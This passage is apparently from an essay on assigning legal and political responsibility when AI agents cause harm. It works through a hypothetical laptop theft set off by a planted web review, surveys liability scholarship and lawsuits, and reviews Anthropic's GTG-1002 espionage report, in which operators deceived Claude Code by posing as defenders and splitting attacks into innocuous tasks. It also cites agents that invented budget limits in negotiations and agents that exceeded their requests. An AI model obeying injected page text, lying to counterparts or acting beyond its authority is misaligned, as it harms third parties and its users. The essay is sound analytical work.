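A user who wanted the laptop would usually have to ask for it, so a log without such a request has a likelihood of only 0.15 under the first explanation. A matching instruction on a web page would be a strange coincidence unless an adversary had put it there. The scores are:

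- User: 0.40 × 0.15 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0003
- Deployer: 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0020
- Model: 0.20 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0008
- Adversary: 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.0504

They add up to 0.0535, so the probability of an adversary is 0.0504 ÷ 0.0535, or about 94%. Doing the same after each piece of evidence shows which one mattered most:

| After | User | Deployer | Model | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
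| The priors alone | 40% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| The logs | 11.4% | 38.1% | 30.5% | 20.0% |
| The web page | 3.6% | 11.9% | 9.5% | 75.0% |
| The re-runs | 0.6% | 3.7% | 1.5% | 94.2% |

Suspicion shifts from Ines to the contractor and the model because of the logs, and then to an adversary because of the page. It is now "very likely", in ODNI's terms, that an adversary was behind the theft.

### If the user planted the page

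The calculation treats the page as something that only an adversary would write. Suppose the investigator now allows that Ines might have planted it. The likelihood of finding the page if she is guilty rises from 0.05 to 0.5. The likelihood that the harm vanishes without it rises from 0.1 to 0.8, because the agent would need her page just as much as a stranger's. Her score becomes

0.40 × 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.0240.

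The other scores stay the same, and the total is now 0.0240 + 0.0020 + 0.0008 + 0.0504 = 0.0772.

| | User | Deployer | Model | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.0240 | 0.0020 | 0.0008 | 0.0504 |
| Probability | 31.1% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 65.3% |

An adversary is now likely, rather than very likely, to have been responsible, and the chance that Ines was responsible has risen from almost none to nearly one in three, although the investigator has found nothing new.

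The assumption behind this change is fairly modest. The 0.5 applies only to the 15% of guilty users whose logs contain no harmful request, so the investigator is assuming that 7.5% of all guilty users, or about one in 13, would plant such a page.

We can also leave the priors aside and compare how strongly the evidence favours an adversary over Ines. In the first calculation, the likelihoods multiply to 0.336 for the adversary and 0.00075 for Ines, a ratio of 448 to 1. In the second, hers multiply to 0.06 because she could have faked the evidence with a single review, so the ratio falls by almost 99%, to 5.6 to 1.

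### Evidence that could separate Ines from a stranger

More re-runs wouldn't help, because the agent responds to the page in the same way whoever wrote it. The investigator needs evidence about the page's author:

- **The review site's records.** The site may have the account, network address and time of posting. If someone posted the review an hour before Ines gave the agent its task, after months in which she hadn't used it, that would be suspicious.
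- **How the agent reached the page.** If Ines's request included a link to the reviews, she will need to explain why collecting laptops required them.
- **The clinic's code.** Whoever wrote the review knew it. Ines could have seen it in the shared mailbox, but a stranger would have needed access to that mailbox, the clinic's email or the repair shop's system.
- **Other victims.** A stranger who plants text on a public page may catch any agent that reads it. If other firms' agents also tried to collect the laptop, the review probably wasn't a cover story for one errand.
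- **The locker and the sale.** Someone rented the locker, opened it and took money for the patient records, and those records may identify a person with no connection to the agent.
- **Trial runs.** A careful user would test the page first. The provider may have earlier sessions in which the same account read successive drafts of the review.

Suppose the provider finds three such trial runs. The investigator might put the likelihood of finding them at 0.3 if Ines planted the page, and at 0.01 under each of the other explanations. The user's score becomes 0.0240 × 0.3 = 0.0072, and the adversary's becomes 0.0504 × 0.01 = 0.000504. The deployer's and model's scores fall to 0.00002 and 0.000008. Ines's probability is then 0.0072 ÷ 0.007732, or about 93%. This one clue, which is hard to fake, moves Ines ahead of the adversary, although the investigator should still rule out a thief using her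 login.

### Where the numbers can mislead

Nobody has counted enough agent-caused harms to know how often each explanation is true, so the priors are guesses. Experience with governments may not help much. In SC Media's *Nation state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks*, Kevin Mandia, then head of the security company Mandiant, suggested that states avoid false flags because they don't want everyone else to use them. He may be right, but an office manager has no such diplomatic reason for restraint, and analysts can count only the false flags they have detected.

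One remedy is to try other priors. Suppose a more suspicious investigator chooses 0.60 for the user, 0.20 for the deployer, 0.15 for the model and 0.05 for the adversary. With the first set of likelihoods, the adversary's probability is still about 86%. With the second set, Ines leads by 65% to 31%. If reasonable priors give opposite answers, an honest investigator would report that the evidence is not yet enough to choose between them.

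An investigator who multiplies likelihoods can also count the same evidence twice. If the investigator finds the review again in a search engine's saved copy and counts it as new evidence with the same likelihoods, 0.6 and 0.05, the result of the first calculation rises from 94% to 99.5%. The saved copy shows that nobody invented the page afterwards, but it provides no further evidence of who wrote the review. Each likelihood should be the probability of the new evidence given the explanation and all the evidence already collected.

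Dependence between pieces of evidence is more dangerous when it is hidden. All three pieces might come from the contractor's log, including the copy of the page that the investigator used for the re-runs. If the contractor forged that log, all three are unreliable, and nothing in the calculation would show it. The investigator could remove much of that risk by getting the page from the review site and the request from the provider.

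The percentages also cover only the explanations on the list. If Ines and the contractor planned the theft together, or someone at the repair shop wrote the review with her help, no column fits, and the calculation divides the probability among the wrong explanations. The investigator can add columns for such combinations, but would have to invent more numbers.

The 65% is the probability that the plan came from an adversary, not the adversary's share of the blame. Even if an adversary was behind the plan, the contractor still let the agent act on instructions from a public web page. The investigator could be almost certain that the contractor was careless while remaining unsure who wrote the review.

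## Deciding who is legally responsible

Suppose the provider finds the three trial runs, and the investigator puts the chance that Ines planned the theft at 93%. That finding concerns where the plan came from, but a court has to decide whether a particular defendant meets every element of a particular crime or civil claim. In English law, for example, theft requires dishonesty and an intention to permanently deprive the owner of the property. If Ines meant to copy the patient records and hand the laptop back, prosecutors might have to charge her with a computer or data offence instead. The contractor may still owe the clinic money for carelessness, despite having planned nothing.

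The standard of proof also varies. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and English judges usually tell juries that they must be sure. In most civil cases, the claimant only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. The clinic would have lost a civil case against Ines when the investigator's figure for her was 31%, but would probably win at 93%. Courts don't attach a percentage to reasonable doubt, but if juries convicted whenever the probability of guilt was 93%, about one in 14 of the people they convicted would be innocent.

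Before the trial runs turned up, there was a 65% chance that the culprit was an unknown adversary, the most likely candidate. That meets the civil standard of proof, but the clinic can't sue someone it can't name. It could instead sue the contractor for negligence, and might win without proving who wrote the review.

### Committing a crime through an innocent person

Under an old rule of criminal law, a person who never touches the victim can be guilty because someone else's act counts as their own. In *R v Michael*, an English case from 1840, a mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and told her it was medicine. The nurse didn't think the baby needed any and left the bottle on the mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old son later gave the baby a dose, and the baby died. A jury convicted the mother of murder, and the reviewing judges upheld the conviction because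 the law treated the boy's act as the mother's.

This rule is called innocent agency. The mother was held responsible even though she had not chosen the boy or expected him to find the bottle. So Ines could hardly avoid responsibility by pointing out that her agent chose Tom.

The Model Penal Code, which many American states have used as a template, has the same rule in section 2.06. It makes a person accountable if they have the mental state the offence requires and cause "an innocent or irresponsible person" to carry out the act. Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, covers committing a crime through another person, "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". That court tries only genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, so the article could matter if an agent directed militia fighters,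 but not if it sent someone to collect laptops. Prosecutors there must normally prove intent and knowledge, and *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) treats the mental state of people who interact with AI systems as a separate problem.

Here is how the rule applies to the four explanations of the laptop theft:

| Source of the plan | Criminal law | Whom the clinic might sue |
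|---|---|---|
| Ines | Ines is guilty, and Tom was her innocent agent | Ines |
| The contractor's carelessness | Nobody intended a theft | The contractor |
| The model's overreach | Nobody intended a theft | Whoever must answer for the agent's conduct |
| An outside adversary | The adversary is guilty, if the police can find them | The adversary, and perhaps the contractor |

The doctrine of innocent agency requires a guilty person behind the innocent one. If the model overreached, the only candidate is the model itself, which prosecutors can't charge because it is not a legal person. Daily Journal's *Who's guilty when AI helps kill* argues that a chatbot, like an animal or a young child, can't be criminally liable because it can't form a blameworthy desire.

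Prosecutors would then have to look at the humans who made or sold the system. The Daily Journal piece predicts that they will rely on the defence that succeeded in *People v. Lauria*, a 1967 California case. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes, but the court held that this knowledge didn't prove he intended to further their business. A general-purpose model has far more lawful customers than Lauria did. As Just Security points out, that makes it difficult to show that a developer or provider intended anyone to use it unlawfully.

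### Krook's twenty combinations

Krook's paper on the AI "criminal mastermind" works through who could face criminal liability, mainly in English law. Its abstract mentions three scenarios, but the full text has five, each with four possible defendants:

| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeds a lawful request | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
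| The user orders a crime | Yes | No | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several users share the agent | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Agents recruit other agents | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Krook counts one combination with clear liability, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine with no liability. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* repeats these totals. The totals match the table only if the ten include the combinations marked "unlikely" and the nine include those marked "very unlikely".

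The gap is smaller than the nine combinations suggest. In five of them, the party is the AI agent itself, which nobody could usefully punish. In another, it is the unknown user, who is still guilty, just as a burglar is guilty even if the police can't identify him. That leaves three combinations in which the law itself seems to provide no defendant: the user and the developer of an agent that exceeds a lawful request, and the developer of an agent that recruits others.

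The combinations also aren't equally common, so nine out of 20 is not the chance that a crime will go unpunished. It is more useful to ask whether a court could convict anyone in each scenario. When an agent exceeds a lawful request, the only candidate is the hired worker, who is innocent if they knew nothing. Krook is right that this scenario can leave no one criminally responsible.

One part of Krook's analysis is out of date. Krook writes that a user who orders one crime is also responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. English courts used to apply that test, but in *R v Jogee* (2016) the UK Supreme Court held that foresight is only evidence of intent. A user who has an agent arrange a burglary, and foresees that one of the hired burglars might kill the occupant, isn't guilty of murder for that reason alone. The gap is therefore slightly wider here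 than Krook suggests.

Krook proposes several reforms:

- Users and hired workers would be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of intent or carelessness, for risks that are common knowledge.
- Knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards would become an offence.
- A court could find a developer guilty on the evidence of its policies and systems, without having to identify a guilty employee.
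- Developers would be strictly liable for harm on the scale of a whole society or economy.

To address users' liability, Krook draws on Britain's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for the harm it causes. Krook rejects punishing the agent because someone can start a new copy under another account and repeat the crime.

Krook's *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated* summarised the paper on the forum LessWrong. A commenter replied that the user in the pyramid-scheme example would almost certainly face civil liability, and that courts already know how to deal with someone who hires a human to make them "lots of money". The commenter also thought strict criminal liability was always a bad idea. This last objection is strongest for hired workers such as Tom. He is not guilty under the doctrine of innocent agency because he knew nothing, but he could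 still be convicted of a strict liability offence, although he had less information than anyone else in the chain.

### Attributing the agent's conduct to people

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay think that existing law already deals with most of the problem. They argue that courts have never observed intent directly, but infer it from what people do and attribute it to companies, which don't have minds either. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, a man claimed that he had signed the sale of his farm as a joke. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had conveyed a serious offer.

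Gervais and Nay separate three questions that people often conflate: whether something is a legal person, whether the law attributes its conduct to somebody, and how institutions should manage the risk it creates. The law can attribute an AI agent's conduct to its deployer even if the agent is not a legal person. American statutes on electronic contracts already bind people to agreements their software made without human review. Employers are also liable for wrongs employees commit in the course of their work. Gervais and Nay argue that in both contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence), someone who delegates more discretion usually takes on more of the risk.

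Gervais and Nay ran 100 simulated negotiations between AI agents. The agents claimed budget limits and cost pressures that were not in their instructions. Gervais and Nay see this as a predictable result of giving an agent a goal and room to pursue it, so a deployer who knows about such behaviour will find it harder to argue that a later lie was unforeseeable.

Criminal liability would rest on recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A court would look for it in the decision to deploy the agent, not at the moment of harm. If the contractor had refused to test the agent to avoid learning how it behaved, the court could treat that refusal as knowledge. But recklessness is enough only for some offences, and theft isn't one of them, so a contractor who was extremely reckless with other people's collection codes would not be guilty of theft for that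 alone.

Gervais and Nay accept much of this. They call criminal law the least tractable area, want it to remain a backstop, and suggest new offences for people who knowingly deploy agents in ways that endanger others. They therefore disagree with Krook less than it first appears. The clearest gap Krook identifies is in criminal law, and they would fill it mostly with civil law.

Their civil argument also has a weak point. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the summary of American agency law that they cite throughout, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. Judges could choose to extend the rules about human agents to programs by analogy, but they would also have to choose the principal. Gervais and Nay would distribute responsibility according to what each party controlled: developers shape the model's behaviour, deployers set its access and safeguards,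 and users decide whether to rely on it. In the laptop case, a court could use this approach to identify the people to consider, but not to determine each person's share of responsibility.

### What California's AB 316 leaves open

AB 316, a California law approved in October 2025, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

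Under California's AB 316, defendants can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. If the laptop theft had happened in California, the contractor couldn't argue that the agent did it by itself, but could argue that a stranger had hijacked it or that Ines's request was too vague. The clinic would need the logs to answer either argument. It would also have to prove negligence or some other ground for its claim, because AB 316 removes a defence without creating a new right to sue. Yao (2026) notes in *Acting with AI* that such laws don't settle how to divide responsibility among the user, the developer and others.

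### Dividing the fault by reading the log

Yao's own proposal is to classify the harmful step by asking four questions that a log can answer:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared scope and permissions?
4. Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by affecting an outsider or doing something irreversible?

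If the chain is intact, the agent pursued an authorised goal by a method that wasn't authorised. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, who is hired for a result and decides how to achieve it. A client generally isn't liable for a contractor's methods, so responsibility moves from the user to the developer or deployer who let the agent act without limits. It moves back towards the user if the user knowingly approved the method.

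If no chain connects the goal to the harm, Yao compares the agent to an employee on a "frolic", who has departed so far from the job that the employer is no longer liable for their actions. The user is then not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

In the laptop case, Ines asked for "everything that's ready", and the log connects her request to the clinic's code. Without asking anybody, the agent then sent someone to take an outsider's property. Under Yao's scheme, Ines would probably owe little, and the main question would be whether the contractor or the developer should have required confirmation before the agent hired Tom.

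One of Yao's real examples shows how the choice of analogy can affect who is liable. In early 2026, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao doesn't think such a general request authorised the payment, and would ask why the system had no spending cap. Under Gervais and Nay's approach, the man might owe the money if the other side reasonably believed that the agent had authority. Both answers could be right, because he might owe the fee under contract law and then recover it from the developer in tort.

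Gervais and Nay's theory conflicts with Yao's when an AI agent harms a stranger. Gervais and Nay hold that giving the agent more discretion tends to increase the principal's risk of liability, whereas Yao holds that a user who leaves all the methods to the agent looks more like the client of an independent contractor and so escapes liability. Existing law contains both rules but doesn't establish which kind of worker an AI agent resembles.

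Both of Yao's comparisons also leave out the worker's own liability. A client may escape liability for an independent contractor's negligence, but the victim can still sue the contractor, and can likewise sue an employee on a frolic. When the worker is an AI agent, the court has to find another defendant, and nothing in the existing rules makes that the developer. Holding the developer liable is therefore a new policy, and the proposal needs a separate justification for it.

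Yao proposes four duties for developers. Their agents should ask before taking high-risk steps, show how uncertain their advice is, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep tamper-evident logs. A court can check for these features without assessing a neural network. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the scheme against decided cases.

If the logs are missing, Yao would let the court draw an inference against whoever controlled them. Zhao and colleagues would have auditors name the missing record and conclude nothing from its absence. The auditors' rule is better for finding out what happened, because companies can lose records by accident. But a court has reason to be stricter, because whoever controls the logs may also have the most to lose if they are disclosed.

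### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. The directive also has rules for dealing with uncooperative defendants.

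Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. In a case about an AI agent, the order could cover transcripts, system prompts and test results.

The directive also tells courts when to presume what the claimant would otherwise have to prove:

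- **A defect**, if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
- **A causal link**, if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- **Either or both**, if proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely.

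The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. But a company can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that an outsider also contributed. If a stranger used hidden text to hijack an agent whose poor security made it defective, the manufacturer would still owe the full amount and would itself have to pursue the stranger.

These rules could help investigators as well as claimants, because a company that withholds its logs risks losing the case. But a court can only order a defendant to disclose evidence it has. A provider that routinely deleted its logs after 30 days may have nothing to disclose, and it isn't clear that a court would presume a defect for that reason.

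The laptop case shows how narrow the directive is. Even if everyone involved were in the EU, the clinic couldn't use it, because only individuals can claim and the directive doesn't cover property used exclusively for work. The patients are individuals, but the thief leaked their data without destroying or corrupting it, and a breach of privacy alone isn't enough. A patient who developed a medically recognised psychological illness might have a claim. The directive would be much more useful if an agent's errand had injured someone or burned down a house. Gervais and Nay note that the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on civil liability for AI.

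### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the intrusion into Hugging Face. The case will test how far a company is legally responsible when its AI agents attack without being told to. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

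California's suit against OpenAI rests on two laws, and neither claim depends on what the agents intended. The Unfair Competition Law bans illegal, unfair or deceptive business practices. Public nuisance law protects rights that a whole community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the state proves this, it will have evidence that OpenAI misled the public, regardless of why the agents acted as they did.

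Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants restitution and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of the roughly 700 attacking agents as one violation, the penalties would come to 700 × $2,500 × 2 = $3.5 million. The court orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than a $3.5 million penalty, though a different way of counting violations could produce a much larger sum.

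Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the suit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the attack, and to stronger safeguards. His first argument may weaken OpenAI's defense, because a problem that every lab has identified is easier to call foreseeable.

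The case has barely begun. Bonta's claims are still allegations, and no court ruling had made the news by early December. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported on 23 November that Bonta had defended the suit in his newsletter. If the court decides whether the attack was foreseeable, its reasoning could also matter in private lawsuits, since foreseeability is one of the issues AB 316 leaves open.

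### Where this leaves the hired worker

Tom's criminal liability depends on what he knew. Krook quotes the English test from *Johnson v. Youden* (1950), under which someone who helps with an offence is liable only if they know at least "the essential matters" that make it one. The prosecution has to prove that Tom had this knowledge, though a court may treat wilful blindness as knowledge. The agent's involvement doesn't protect a worker who did know, because English courts can convict a participant even when they can't convict whoever gave the instruction.

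In practice, Tom's position is worst when nobody can identify the user. He may then be the only human the police can name, and Krook warns that they will have a strong incentive to find a way to hold him responsible. Even if he is eventually released, much of the damage may remain. The two women in the Kim Jong-nam case each spent about two years in custody before they were released.

Civil law can be harder on an innocent person than criminal law. In England, someone who deals with another person's goods as if entitled to do so can be liable for "conversion" even if they acted in good faith. In *Hollins v Fowler* (1875), a broker who innocently bought cotton from a fraudster and resold it had to pay the true owner. Judges have made some allowance for carriers who merely move goods. Tom's honesty alone would not protect him, but that allowance may.

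Krook thinks courts may eventually expect workers to take reasonable care when they deal with AI agents. A worker who accepted a huge money transfer without checking where it came from could then be negligent. This seems fair for money transfers, because people already know they are risky. It is much less clear what Tom should have checked. The repair shop, which accepted the code and handed him the box, was far better placed to know whose laptop was inside.

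### Liability without fault

The clinic could avoid most of these arguments if someone had to pay regardless of fault. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online essay written after the Hugging Face attack, proposes that anyone who deploys a model should be liable for its actions as if they were their own. If a crime requires intent, the court would ask whether the AI had it. The essay uses "deploy" to mean running the model, so Anthropic would be liable for Claude even on Google's hardware, and a private person would be liable for a model on their own computer. In the laptop case, the provider would therefore probably pay, not the contractor.

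The essay's main argument is that regulation works best when the party most able to prevent a harm bears its full cost, because that party then invests in prevention instead of procedures that make it look blameless. A commenter adds what may be a better argument. If companies are liable only for negligence, a company that tests its model and finds a danger has created evidence against itself, so it has a reason not to test. Under a no-fault rule, the company pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger, so it has good reason to test. Gervais and Nay's point about wilful blindness partly addresses this problem, but a claimant would have to show that the company deliberately avoided testing.

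The proposal is least convincing in criminal law. Another commenter would accept paying the medical bills if their dog bit someone, but not being punished as if they had bitten the victim themselves. A criminal conviction expresses blame, which a provider that took every reasonable precaution doesn't deserve. Critics also noted that prosecutors rarely charge a company over one employee's misconduct, and that individuals could avoid the rule by setting up a limited company to run the model. One critic repeatedly asked for a realistic case in which existing remedies were too weak and criminal liability would help, but found no reply satisfactory. These objections are all much weaker against a rule that applies only to compensation.

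Even the civil version may make the wrong company pay. The provider could not have known that the mailbox contained other people's collection codes, but the contractor could have dealt with the problem in one sentence. If the provider always pays, the contractor has less reason to write that sentence. The law could let the provider compensate the clinic first and then recover the money from the contractor, but the two companies would still need the same transcripts and re-runs as before to argue about fault.

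Under a no-fault rule, the clinic wouldn't have to prove which of the four explanations was true, but it would still have to show whose model had hired Tom. If it was an open-weight model on somebody's home computer, its owner might be unable to pay. Yao suggests strict liability, compulsory insurance or a no-fault fund for victims whom the responsible party can't compensate. A fund could pay even when nobody had identified the agent, though it wouldn't deter whoever was running the agent.

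## Publicly blaming a state

Courts can rarely try a foreign government, because states are generally immune from each other's courts. Suppose instead that the clinic in the laptop theft treats exiled opponents of a foreign government, and that the agent that hired Tom belongs to a small security company in that country, working under contract for its intelligence service. Nobody will extradite the company's staff, but the government of the country where Tom collected the laptops can still announce who it thinks was responsible.

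Ministers choose whether to name anyone, how much evidence to release and what to do next, so two governments with the same evidence may act differently. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argue that attribution "is what states make of it". They mean that the political stakes, above all the damage, determine how much a government spends on an investigation and how sure it needs to be before acting, not that it can pick any culprit it likes.

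### From the errand to the intelligence service

Rid and Buchanan divide the work into three levels:

| Level | What analysts want to know | In the clinic case |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | How the attack worked | How the agent got the collection code and hired Tom |
| Operational | The attack's overall design and the attacker's profile | Whether the company ran similar errands elsewhere, and with what resources |
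| Strategic | Who was responsible, and why | Whether the intelligence service wanted the records, and what for |

Uncertainty usually grows as the questions become more political. The provider's logs may establish how the agent hired Tom, but they won't record a phone call between the company and the intelligence service.

Analysts therefore need a wider range of sources at the strategic level, which Rid and Buchanan call a wider "aperture". Their example is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into American government and university computers that came to light in 1998. Investigators started with digital traces, then added intercepted communications and human informants. They also used old overhead images of suspect buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment there. They eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty,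 which few companies could have done.

Senior officials can also bias the analysis. Rid and Buchanan warn that analysts may produce the findings their superiors expect. If ministers already regard the foreign government as an enemy, they may accept its contract with the company as proof that it ordered the theft. Rid and Buchanan recommend that leaders question the analysis and, if the stakes are high enough, have a separate team repeat it.

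### How much to publish

Publishing evidence can expose an informant or show an adversary which of its systems are being watched. Governments sometimes publish almost no evidence, as the United States did when it blamed North Korea. Rid and Buchanan think officials are often too cautious. They argue that details make an accusation more credible, let outside experts correct or extend it, and help other potential victims defend themselves.

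Two American accusations differed in how explicitly they blamed a state. In 2012, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta described an attack on the Saudi oil company Aramco and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later, without explicitly connecting the two. In 2014, the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers, naming six victim organisations and describing the stolen data. Even the indictment contained little forensic evidence, and the security company Mandiant had published more about the same military unit 15 months earlier.

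Mandiant's report disrupted the activity it described, which stopped for 41 days and stayed below its normal level until nearly 160 days after publication. But a report doesn't have to name a country to have an effect. Rid and Buchanan note that two other hacking operations, Miniduke and Icefog, disappeared after Kaspersky published reports on them that identified no suspected country.

Governments also choose what to do after an accusation. In December 2025, Britain sanctioned two Chinese companies that it accused of carrying out cyberattacks and supporting state-linked operations. China rejected this as political manipulation in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the UK’s Sanctions on Two China-based Companies* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). In August 2026, American authorities seized internet domains that they said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used. China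 replied that the American statement "lacks evidence", according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

China has made accusations in the same way. In October 2025, its Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of attacking China's national time centre. Fortune (2025) reported that the ministry said it had evidence but did not include it in its post. When neither side publishes enough evidence for outsiders to check, people are likely to believe whichever government they already trust.

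### When a contractor's act counts as the state's

A government can accuse another of being "behind" an attack without making a legal claim. To hold that state responsible under international law, it has to show that the conduct legally counts as that state's own. The usual starting point is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts rely on them heavily.

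If intelligence officers ran the agent themselves, their state would be responsible for their conduct even if they exceeded their orders. Under Article 8, as reproduced by the ICRC, the conduct of private people counts as a state's if they were "acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" that state. Mačák, who has studied how the article applies to cyber operations, reads instructions, direction and control as three separate standards, any one of which is enough.

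International courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over an armed group to be responsible for its acts. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels. The court did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because that would have required US "effective control" of the operations in which they took place. In *Tadić* (1999), the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal required only "overall control" of an organised armed group, meaning that the state supports the group and helps plan its activities in general. The International Court of Justice rejected that looser test for state responsibility in 2007, and Eatwell's *State Responsibility for the Unlawful Conduct of Armed Groups* treats effective control as the test under Article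 8.

In the clinic case, the accusing government would need different evidence for each:

| Test | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The intelligence service told the company to steal the clinic's records |
| Effective control | Its officers directed this operation, for instance by approving the target and deciding when to go ahead |
| Overall control | It supported the company and helped plan its operations in general, even if it had never heard of the clinic |

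Overall control would be easiest to prove, but in *Tadić* the tribunal applied it to groups with a military-style hierarchy. For individuals and loose groups, it required specific instructions or the state's public approval afterwards. A company with a dozen hackers might not qualify as an organised group.

None of these tests seems to require the service to know about Tom. If it ordered the theft and left the method to the company, the company could choose to hire a stranger through an agent. The accusation is much harder to sustain if the service asked only for public information about the clinic and the agent decided by itself to take a laptop. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions doesn't generally take on the risk that someone will carry them out unlawfully. Under the effective control test, the theft would have to be an integral part of an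 operation the service was directing. A service that wants deniability therefore has a reason to give its contractor vague instructions, and the contractor has a reason to give the agent vague ones too.

The accuser must also show that the act broke an international obligation, but international law has no general ban on peacetime spying. That is one reason governments often accuse each other of espionage without citing any legal rule.

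Official statements can describe much less state involvement than Article 8 requires. In September 2026, three American agencies accused Chinese AI companies of copying the abilities of American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (La Nación, 2026). Being aware of conduct is not the same as instructing or controlling it, though a state that knowingly lets others use its territory to harm another state may breach a separate duty.

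### Anthropic's report on GTG-1002

The best-known accusation based on an AI company's own logs came in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, for an operation the company had detected in mid-September. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

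The operators told the model that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. Their software also split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a password, that looked harmless on their own. An agent that hires several people for separate errands hides its plan from them in much the same way, but here humans hid the plan from the model.

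Anthropic estimated that the model carried out 80–90% of the tactical work and humans did the rest. It based this estimate on the volume, speed and pattern of requests, which at times reached several operations per second. In its example of a database theft, the model worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes.

These figures measure labour and reveal little about responsibility. Humans chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack and the use of stolen passwords, and decided what data to take. They also had to check the model's claims, because it produced false results, including passwords that didn't work. On this account, it is unusually clear that the harmful plan came from the operators, but who employed them is still an open question.

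### The evidence against China

Anthropic did not explain in its report why it blamed China. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times story, noted that Anthropic claimed "high confidence" but had not named the targets or disclosed how it identified the hackers. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said he was not familiar with the report and objected to "accusations made without evidence".

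Critics focused on the report's lack of indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that defenders can search for in their own systems. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* contrasts the report with a recent advisory on Chinese espionage from several governments, which included detailed indicators. Without indicators, other organisations couldn't check whether the same group had attacked them. According to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint, and another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report a "marketing stunt". Other analysts could have compared the indicators with those of known groups, though indicators alone would not have proved that a government was involved.

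Anthropic gave its reasons a month later. On 17 December, Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath to two congressional subcommittees. His written statement, printed in House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), gives three grounds:

- **Infrastructure.** The operators reached their Claude accounts through a sophisticated network that hid their location, and Anthropic had technical evidence from that network. This may be the strongest ground, but the statement contains no details, so outsiders can't assess it.
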